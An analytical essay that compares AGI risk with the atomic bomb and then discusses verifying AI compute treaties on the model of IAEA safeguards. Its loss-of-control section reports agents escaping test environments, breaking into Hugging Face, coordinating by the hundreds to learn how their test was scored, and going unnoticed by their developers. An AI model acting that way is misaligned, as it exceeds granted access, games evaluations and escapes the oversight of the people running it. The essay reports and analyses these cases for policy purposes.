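The dangers of the atomic bomb were also predicted before one existed. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, described its likely effects for the British government in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940). They calculated that a bomb made from uranium-235, the rare light form of uranium, would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite. The blast would probably destroy life across the centre of a big city, and for days afterwards the radiation would kill anyone who entered the area. They doubted that a country could use such a bomb without killing large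 numbers of civilians, and thought this might make it unsuitable for Britain.

Frisch and Peierls acknowledged that they had no direct experiments to go on, but most of their reasoning used well-established nuclear physics. The only uncertainty they admitted was the critical size, the amount of uranium-235 needed for an explosion. They estimated it at about a pound and proposed separating a small sample to check. A bare sphere of uranium-235 actually needs to weigh about 50 kilograms, roughly a hundred times their estimate. This made a bomb much harder to build than they expected, but no less dangerous. The Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT.

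Before anyone had demonstrated a bomb, the paper by Frisch and Peierls led the British government to set up the MAUD Committee, which studied whether one was feasible. The paper also helped to start the British and American bomb projects. Frisch and Peierls had recommended building a bomb because they thought Germany might be working on one and no shelter would protect people from it, so the best response was to have one too. Governments can therefore believe a prediction of danger and respond by building the dangerous thing faster. AI developers now do the same, saying that a less careful rival would otherwise get there first.

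American scientists also had to consider a harm that nobody intended. In 1942 some of them wondered whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and whether the fusion would then spread through the whole atmosphere. It could spread only if newly heated air produced more energy than it lost as radiation. The physicists therefore calculated a safety factor:

S = energy lost / energy produced

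If S stays above 1, the reaction dies out. The best-known account of the calculation is a 1946 Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and a third colleague. Where they lacked measurements, they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, such as treating nitrogen nuclei as far more reactive than they probably were. Even so, S never fell below about 1.6, and it fell that low only at temperatures above 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air to such a temperature would have taken the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of uranium, whereas less than a kilogram underwent fission in the Hiroshima bomb.

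*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* concludes with confidence, but not certainty, that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. It notes a remote chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommends further work because the argument was complex and the experimental basis weak. Teller had told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because physicists were then extrapolating further from what they knew. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports, by contrast, that physicists knew before the test that igniting the atmosphere was impossible.

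The physicists had a good argument about a mechanism, and the precise probability later attached to their work added nothing to it. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the world had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not see how any calculation would have produced such a number. He asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, and Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large.

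Predictions based on good physics can also be wrong. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll with about two and a half times the predicted force, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would hardly react. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

Nobody can yet do a similar calculation for AGI. Researchers have no measured quantity that corresponds to the rate at which hot air loses energy, and no agreed way to choose assumptions that err on the side of overstating the danger. They have to infer how more capable systems might behave from how present ones do.

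### Misuse

People might use AGI to attack others. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a system that helps scientists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* notes that the head of an AI company does not launch a weapon; the harm comes later, when other people misuse a model the company has released. For this reason, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, treat a laboratory's decision to release a model as one that can directly affect the danger from weapons of mass destruction.

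Attackers already use AI to break into computers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese government had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had got into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's 2025 definition, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI made the judgement itself, but it had some reason not to exaggerate, because the designation meant restricting a product it wanted to sell. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

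The designation concerns what the unrestricted model could do for an attacker. The death toll would depend on what the attacker hit and how quickly the victims recovered. Nobody has seen an AI-assisted attack that killed large numbers of people.

For biological and chemical weapons, the danger is still mostly an inference. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons. They would still need materials and laboratory skill, just as the boy in Orlando, who had a drawing of a bomb, still needed uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) compares AI to having more physics PhDs, which also makes it easier for a country to build terrible weapons but which nobody regulates as a weapon. But a physicist takes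 many years to train, can refuse to help and cannot be copied. If AGI could give anyone trying to make these weapons expert help in correcting each mistake, it would remove one of the main reasons so few have succeeded.

### Loss of control

AGI might also cause harm that nobody wanted. Developers train a model by rewarding results rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and they can't yet reliably tell what it has learned to pursue. The argument for catastrophe is that a system may learn an aim that differs from what its makers meant. A capable system may then seek more resources and access and try to avoid being switched off, because these help with almost any aim. If it is much more capable than the people supervising it, they may be unable to stop it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the most extreme version of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone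 Dies*.

Some of this has now happened on a small scale. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, could attack computers. The agents got out of the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers running the test did not know about this, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. According to OpenAI's August 2026 report on the incident, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

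METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. Google and Meta have also reported models that left their test environments and reached the internet without permission, according to Minval, an Azerbaijani news site.

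These incidents are good evidence, from real systems rather than thought experiments, for the early steps of the argument. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but they did it because it was useful for their task. Hundreds of them cooperated, and the company that made them did not notice in time.

The evidence for the later steps is much weaker. The agents were in a hacking test, so attacking computers was close to what OpenAI had asked of them. METR's account contains no sign that the agents meant to hurt people or had plans that went beyond the test, and OpenAI contained them. To cause human extinction, a system would have to keep pursuing some harmful aim against determined opposition and succeed. The incidents are evidence that developers are more likely to lose control of a more capable system for a while, but they are little evidence about whether people could then regain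 it.

### A sudden shift of power

Even if its makers kept control of it, AGI could be dangerous because of who they were. The first state to have it might gain so large a military advantage that rivals would have to obey, or rivals might attack to prevent that. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, discusses whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive tools more widely available, and whether the greater danger lies in the race itself or in the uncertain period before AGI arrives.

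The nuclear balance depends on each side's ability to strike back after being attacked. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) is a warning that a lead in AI could take this ability away. An AI system might, for instance, find submarines and mobile missile launchers that are now hard to locate. It would have to be extremely good at it. Suppose that a country has 200 hidden weapons, and that an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all:

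0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

The system would need a success rate of about 99.65 per cent on each weapon to have an even chance of succeeding against all of them. A sensible government would not start a war on those odds. But its rival might not know how good the system was, and out of fear might prepare its forces to launch at a moment's notice or strike at data centres.

Nobody has observed AI cause a shift of this kind. The closest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not use its monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union, and the monopoly did not deter Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948. But this precedent is only mildly reassuring, because the United States had few bombs at first, and AGI might be able to design new weapons and run companies, which bombs could not do.

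### What AI researchers expect

Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and hundreds of other leading figures in AI signed the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The statement showed that the worry was respectable, but it gave no probability, date or mechanism, so people with very different views could sign it.

In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest at the danger from AI, and a colleague who leads one of the company's safety teams then put the chance that AI would kill everyone above 10 per cent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Paul Christiano, who helped develop a standard method of training models on human feedback, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).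 These people know the technology well, but they may have chosen safety work because they were already worried.

The newest large survey of AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has run such surveys since 2016. It collected the answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. Its main question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for the previous round, in October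 2023, and the median was 5 per cent (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

AI Impacts sent its latest invitation to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and it analysed 1,580 of the responses. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends its 2023 survey by noting that 95 per cent of those who began it finished. This makes it unlikely that many optimists gave up halfway, but they may still have been less likely to start. If nobody who ignored the latest invitation would have given a figure of 10 per cent or more, the share of all those invited who would do so is about 5 per cent instead of 51. This is an extreme assumption, but the survey cannot rule out a milder bias in the same direction. The result could also be biased in the other direction, since researchers at the leading companies now publish less and were probably under-represented.

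The wording of the questions also matters. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they did not give the same chance to it being possible to automate every occupation until 2098, though the two events sound nearly the same. If a change of phrase can move their answers by 56 years, they probably do not have a precise probability of extinction in mind either. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' view that asking about extinction encourages people to take it seriously.

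A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that extinction was not their main worry. This does not contradict the AI Impacts result. A researcher can think human extinction has a 5 per cent chance of happening and still mention disinformation first, because it is already happening.

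Other recent surveys covered different questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts. Participants had to have worked on AI risks or governance, and they revised their answers over three rounds after seeing one another's reasons. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But a loss of more than $100 billion, which a severe hurricane can cause, was enough to count as a catastrophe. In a smaller poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

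Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question and got about the same answer, 10 per cent, as AI Impacts got from people. He warns that the models probably learned the figure partly from published surveys, so their answer doesn't independently confirm it. Human experts also read those surveys, so their estimates may not be independent either.

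A government should take these numbers as evidence that concern is common among people who understand the technology, but they are much less useful as estimates of the risk. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that forecasts of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to count and no theory to calculate from. Astronomers, by contrast, can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from craters and orbits. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is sound, but it applies equally to a confident estimate that the risk is close to zero.

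### The case that AI is a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the most developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity did, and about as gradually, because a new method has to become a product and people then have to reorganise their work around it. Organisations also want evidence before they let AI make decisions in hospitals, power grids and other settings where mistakes can kill. Society should therefore have time to find faults and write rules.

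Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A clever system can do little harm unless it can act on the world, and people decide how much access to give it. Developers and users can limit its permissions, monitor it and design it to fail safely, as engineers do with other unreliable components, without first having to give it perfect aims. Businesses have a strong reason to do so, because a system they cannot control is of little use to them. To counter misuse, they would rather strengthen the defences attackers must overcome, such as computer security and the screening of dangerous biological materials. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose treating AI like nuclear material because that would concentrate the technology in a few companies and governments, so that one failure or abuse could harm everyone.

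The 2026 intrusions are a problem for part of this account, because slow adoption gives little protection from a system that escapes from its developer's laboratory before any customer has it. The agents also obtained access that nobody had decided to give them. However, people discovered the attack on Hugging Face through ordinary security work and contained it before it caused widespread damage, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to cope. They and the people who fear extinction mainly disagree about whether such defences would still work against a system much better at hacking and planning than the defenders, a question that experiments with weaker systems cannot settle.

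The danger may also be less sudden. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* compares it to nuclear winter, the global cooling and famine that might follow a nuclear war, rather than to the explosions. On this view, AI would do its worst damage by disrupting many connected systems, and disinformation and political polarisation are early signs. Like that damage, nuclear winter has never been observed. Scientists predicted it from climate models in the 1980s and still disagree about how severe it would be.

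### Whether a general-purpose technology can be treated like a weapon

The AI Frontiers article accepts that AI has risks but objects to the nuclear comparison, mainly because AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas the most important use of splitting the atom in world politics is the bomb. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. The article argues that a government that restricted AI the way it restricts bomb material would give up far greater medical, commercial and scientific benefits. It adds that even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more valuable gradually, and that efforts to keep AI from spreading would probably fail because software is easy to copy.

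Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military use and that AI has no such line. They exaggerate how clear the line is for nuclear technology, as the long disputes over enrichment plants show, but they are right about AI. For example, a model that can find software flaws for a company to repair can also help a thief find them.

This is a strong objection to controlling all AI, but a weaker reason to think that AI is safe, because something can be both useful and dangerous. Biology is a general-purpose science, and most governments leave it largely alone while restricting who may keep smallpox or anthrax. They also treat uranium differently depending on how enriched it is. If part of AI were dangerous enough, they could restrict that part and leave the rest alone.

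Defenders of strict limits reply that they want the limits to cover only the most capable systems. Klyman and Piliero accept that rules on computing power could control who builds cutting-edge models, but they think preventing misuse of a model would be nearly impossible once it has been built. The AI Frontiers article also concedes that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons, but it calls the idea ambiguous and unproven.

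The reply works for only some proposals. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 20 times that much compute in training. The limit would block successors to products that hundreds of millions of people already use, so its supporters have to argue that the danger justifies giving up those successors.

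A higher limit would affect fewer people at first, but better methods would gradually undermine it. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, then a system that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take a tenth of that in about 27 months:

8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27

The government would have to lower the limit by the same factor to keep that system out of reach. It would have to do so again after another 27 months, and the rule would begin to affect smaller companies and universities. A limit on the most capable systems therefore either works only temporarily or gradually becomes a limit on ordinary ones.

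How well the reply works also depends on the danger. It works best for loss of control, because a system that people can't stop would presumably be among the most capable. It works less well for misuse, because a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough, and cheap models may reach that level a year or two after the leading models do. If the danger is a shift of power between states, a limit helps only if the rivals accept it too.

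### Acting without a Hiroshima

Ankit Panda and Christopher David LaRoche, who study nuclear policy, raised a political objection in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026. According to Minval, which published a Russian version, they argue that governments have to win public support for controlling AI while the danger is still abstract. The recent escapes from test environments alarmed officials in Washington, but their meaning is ambiguous, they were remote from most people's lives, and they did no large-scale damage. AI has therefore had no moment like the use of the bomb in 1945, when fear turned into political action. In their podcast notes, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), they recommend governing AI at home before attempting international agreements, rather than waiting for such a moment.

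A visible disaster would surely persuade people more than any survey, but Hiroshima did less to bring nuclear weapons under control than this suggests. It ended the argument about whether the bomb was destructive, and the Soviet Union responded by speeding up its own project. The plan for international control failed within about a year. The NPT opened for signature only in 1968, after the Cuban missile crisis and after five countries had tested bombs.

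An AI disaster might have a similarly mixed effect. If a model helped someone kill thousands of people, that would prove the danger of misuse, and governments might restrict public access while racing to build better models for their own defence. It would prove much less about loss of control. Smaller escapes can show whether people are getting better or worse at containing these systems, but nobody would survive to act on a direct demonstration that AI can cause extinction. A government that wants to prevent extinction has to decide before then, using the kind of evidence that Frisch and Peierls offered in 1940, and it currently has much less of that evidence for AI.

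## Whether outsiders can check what is being built

A government that takes a declaration seriously also needs to find out what the builder is doing while there is still time to respond. Nuclear inspectors have tracked uranium and plutonium for this purpose for more than half a century, and several research groups now want inspectors to track AI chips in a similar way.

### How nuclear safeguards work

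Inspectors focus on nuclear material because it is the hardest part of a bomb project to hide. Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that a state can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory, but enriching uranium or extracting plutonium takes large plants or gives off traces that outsiders can detect.

The procedure is much like a bank audit. A state without nuclear weapons gives the IAEA a list of its nuclear material and the designs of the plants that hold it. Plant operators keep accounts, and the state reports what arrives, leaves or gets lost. About once a year, the operator measures everything in the plant. Inspectors compare the results with the books, count containers, weigh some of them and take samples. Between visits they rely on cameras, and on seals that show whether anybody has opened a container. For each period they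 calculate

M = B + I − O − E

where B is the stock at the beginning, I is what came in, O is what went out, and E is the stock measured at the end. M is the material unaccounted for. It is rarely zero, because no measurement is perfect, so inspectors have to judge whether it is too large to be an error.

IAEA inspectors aim to detect whether a state has diverted a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. The agency sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium containing at least 20 per cent uranium-235). Both figures allow for waste during manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, so a skilled builder could manage with less than 8 kg. How quickly inspectors need to detect a diversion depends on how much work the material still needs. The agency's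 usual goal is to detect it within a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and a year for uranium that a state would have to enrich further.

These goals are hard to meet at the largest plants. Suppose inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg of plutonium and only a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If measurement errors are normally distributed, the standard error of M can be at most 8 ÷ 3.3, or about 2.4 kg. A large reprocessing plant can separate 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, so an error of 1 per cent comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such a plant have to measure more often than once a year and rely heavily on cameras and seals.

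Accounting also cannot detect material that a state never declared, which is how Iraq hid its programme in the 1980s. In response, the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must also report on uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and enrichment research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit undeclared places to resolve questions, usually at 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces there for microscopic particles.

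Such particles can be very revealing. In 2003 inspectors took swabs at a workshop in Tehran that Iran had recently renovated, and found enriched uranium. Iran then admitted testing centrifuges there, but said the most highly enriched particles had arrived on second-hand parts from abroad. Two years later the agency concluded that the evidence mostly supported that explanation. Inspectors had found the uranium quickly, but needed much longer to work out who had enriched it.

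### Checks inside a state and between states

The IAEA mainly checks what happens inside a state. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) distinguish this from arms control verification, in which states that have agreed to limits check on each other. Arms control verification has no standard method. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors watched the gates of each other's former missile factories, whereas the network that detects nuclear tests uses only remote sensors. Panda and McKeon observe that people who apply nuclear history to AI often don't distinguish between the two kinds of verification.

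Safeguards under the NPT apply mainly to states that have renounced nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear-weapon states let inspectors into only the facilities they choose. An AI agency that similarly exempted the United States and China would miss most of the leading developers. If the two countries agreed to limit their AI development, each would be checking on a rival that might gain a great deal by cheating, so arms control would be a closer model than NPT safeguards.

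A government can more easily check companies on its own territory, since it can demand records, search buildings and prosecute people who lie. So far, though, governments have mostly relied on what the companies tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP; an American order on reporting, which President Trump revoked in January 2025; and Britain's voluntary testing. All three relied on figures from the developers, and none included an independent technical way to check them.

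### From plutonium to chips

Most proposals for checking AI agreements adapt the safeguards system piece by piece.

| Nuclear safeguards | AI counterpart | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | AI chips | Training does not use chips up, and anyone can copy the finished model |
| Significant quantity | A limit on training compute | Better methods reach the same capability with less compute |
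| Declared nuclear facilities | Registered data centres | Harmless and dangerous training look alike |

Chips are easier to control than uranium in one respect, because many countries can mine uranium but only a few companies make advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and that three firms supply the special memory the processors need. An agency that watched these companies could follow nearly every new AI chip from the factory to a data centre.

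Inspectors need to know how chips are used as well as where they are. An accurate inventory will show that plutonium is missing if a state takes some for a bomb, but it won't reveal a forbidden training run, which leaves every chip in place. In this respect, chips are more like centrifuges than uranium. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call tracking chip use "compute accounting". A data centre records what its chips do, lets verifiers check the record (for instance by running some of the work again), and shows that too few unexplained hours remain for a forbidden run.

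The margin for error is small. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 chip working at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a run of that size takes

10²⁴ ÷ (1.44 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 694,000 chip-hours.

A data centre with 100,000 such chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The forbidden run would use less than 1 per cent of them, the same size as the error that troubles inspectors at a reprocessing plant. If the centre used all its chips at once, it could finish the run in seven hours, so inspectors would have to monitor the chips continuously rather than visit monthly. They would have longer to catch a larger project, since matching the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that went into Grok 4 would occupy the whole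 centre for nearly five months.

The finished model is even harder to track than the chips. It is a file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. A trillion weights of one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so an inventory shows no loss. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies. Scher and colleagues want to prevent dangerous models from being trained, because controlling the use of existing ones would take much more invasive measures.

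Inspectors would also have trouble telling dangerous training from ordinary training. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons usually need about 90 per cent, and an instrument can measure the difference. But a company might use the same chips and much the same code to train a medical assistant and a system that is good at planning cyberattacks, and one model might do both jobs. According to Ansari, software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. The operators were cooperating in those tests, however, and the software only distinguished training from other computing and could not determine what the trained model would be able to do.

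### A fixed limit and improving methods

The amount of uranium in a bomb depends on physics. Better designs need less, but no design works with a thousandth of a significant quantity. The compute needed for a given AI capability has no known minimum of this kind. Scher and colleagues take from Ho and colleagues the estimate that it falls to about a third each year. If a treaty fixes the limit at L and methods improve by a factor of g a year, then after t years a run at the limit can achieve what would have taken

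L × gᵗ

with the methods in use when the treaty began. With L = 10²⁴ and g = 3, the limit becomes steadily weaker:

| Years after the treaty | Equivalent compute with the original methods | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | The limit itself |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | More than the compute used for GPT-4 |
| 6 | 7.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | More than the compute used for Grok 4 |

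Without anyone breaking the rule, the most capable lawful model would have improved over those six years as much as if its developer had used 729 times the compute. If the parties lowered the limit to keep pace, they would also have to look for ever smaller groups of chips. If they began by registering every group of more than 16 H100s, after three years they would have to register anything with more than about 0.6 of an H100's computing power, and eventually they would be inspecting ordinary computers.

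The factor of three is uncertain. A single invention can reduce the compute required by more than an average year of progress does, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of about seven. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites evidence that some of the most important improvements have different effects in small and large training runs, so a developer held below the limit might not get the full benefit. If the true factor were only 1.5, the limit would take about 16 years to weaken as much as it does in six years in the table.

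### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is among the most detailed attempts to deal with these problems. Its purpose is to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states through an Executive Council, and a technical body would do the daily work. The rules for training have three levels:

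- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval and has to accept monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is banned. Further training of a model that already exists is banned above 10²³ FLOP.

The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars. People could keep using existing models whose training exceeded the upper limit, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP), but could not train new models above the limit.

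Every group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Running at a realistic but optimistic speed, a group of that size would take about a week to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one. States would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory.

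Monitoring inside declared facilities would be much closer than at most nuclear plants. Before a training run in the middle band, a developer would have to submit all its code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors would be in the building, and both would have to approve the run in writing. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and repeat some of the declared work. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA as a precedent because it operates more than 1,400 cameras and has placed over 23,000 seals.

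The draft also bans research into better general-purpose training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways of training across many small sites. Its drafters say such bans are normally a bad idea but think this one is necessary, because better methods would otherwise make the limits on compute ineffective. To check on research, officials would interview scientists, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a small enough number to follow.

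If a state suspected a breach, it could ask for an explanation within five days and then request a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Confirmed breaches could lead to sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attack.

The arrangements for challenge inspections seem seriously flawed. An inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's council votes to stop it. The draft partly makes up for this flaw by giving the American and Chinese intelligence services all the information the technical body collects. But a government that learned of a hidden data centre from its spies would still have no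 guaranteed way to get inspectors inside.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers are guesses and that neither government currently wants such an agreement. They are fairly confident that states could find data centres with 10,000 chips or more, but unsure about those with 1,000. Their rule starts at 16 chips, though they expect that data centres with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find.

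### Which methods are ready

The methods that are ready today mostly rely on people and paperwork. Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that inspectors could begin visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, but that most of the other methods they examined needed years of research. In 2026 Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated 20 hardware methods and reached a similar conclusion. Cloud companies' billing records and measurements of electricity use are already usable, although the electricity measurements give only a rough idea of what a building is being used for.

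The methods that would matter most in a treaty between rivals are the least developed. They include on-chip meters that count operations, and cryptographic proofs that a training run was the one the developer declared. Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. He thinks the meters need only leave evidence of tampering, as an IAEA seal does, because making them impossible to break is unrealistic. He also warns that chip production may become less concentrated in the meantime, which would make verification harder.

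Recent engineering work has tried to reduce the trust that such methods require. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the traffic between a data centre's computers and the outside world. Verifiers could later use the record as evidence of what the chips had done, without relying on security features in each chip. The method does not address undeclared data centres. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests practising on a smaller problem, which is checking compliance with existing US restrictions on advanced chip exports. An auditor could check where the chips ended up by directing a live video tour of the buyer's data centre. Governments could use what they learned in a later treaty.

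Koopmanschap and Barten asked which part of a treaty would fail first as dangerous training came to need fewer chips. They compared eight proposals and divided the work into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect monitoring and tracking to remain possible, because inspectors can follow each chip individually and can shut down a facility as a last resort. They expect finding hidden chips to become unmanageable, because a small data centre looks like any other building and employs few people who might reveal it. The proposals also cover this part less thoroughly.

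Epoch AI has located the facilities that hold about 15 per cent of the world's estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips, though it looked only for large sites and used only public information. It has traced 15.7 million of the chips to an owner. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site just under that size could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. Intelligence agencies can presumably find much more than Epoch AI has, but they would be looking for sites far smaller than those satellites reliably detect.

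Hidden research would be even harder to find. Scher reports that developers worked out about half of the innovations in two leading models with less computing power than eight H100s provide. The draft treaty would let anyone own twice the computing power of eight H100s without declaring it. He knows of no method that could find all such groups of chips. Researchers need more chips to confirm that an idea works at scale, and inspectors might notice them at that stage. Of the 28 ways he lists to check on research, he thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are the best for uncovering secret projects. Both are ready now, but they depend on somebody knowing about the project and being willing to talk, which will become less likely if AI systems do more of the research.

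Most of this work comes from people who want an agreement. Scher worked on three of the studies, and his institute thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Koopmanschap and Barten belong to the Existential Risk Observatory, which also campaigns about this danger. Supporters of an agreement might exaggerate what inspectors could do, so their doubts about hidden data centres are especially credible. Their confidence about monitoring known chips deserves more caution, partly because Koopmanschap and Barten set aside legal, commercial and political obstacles.

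### The dead zone and the problem of secrets

Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to verification in the nuclear case were political, and they expect the same with AI. In 2023, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explained why some technologies are harder to verify than others. In their account, it depends on how easily inspectors can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is embedded in both the armed forces and the civilian economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors need a lot of access to detect cheating. If the technology is deeply embedded, that access exposes many unrelated secrets. When both are true, inspections thorough enough to catch cheating reveal more than states can accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" for arms control, and they place AI in it.

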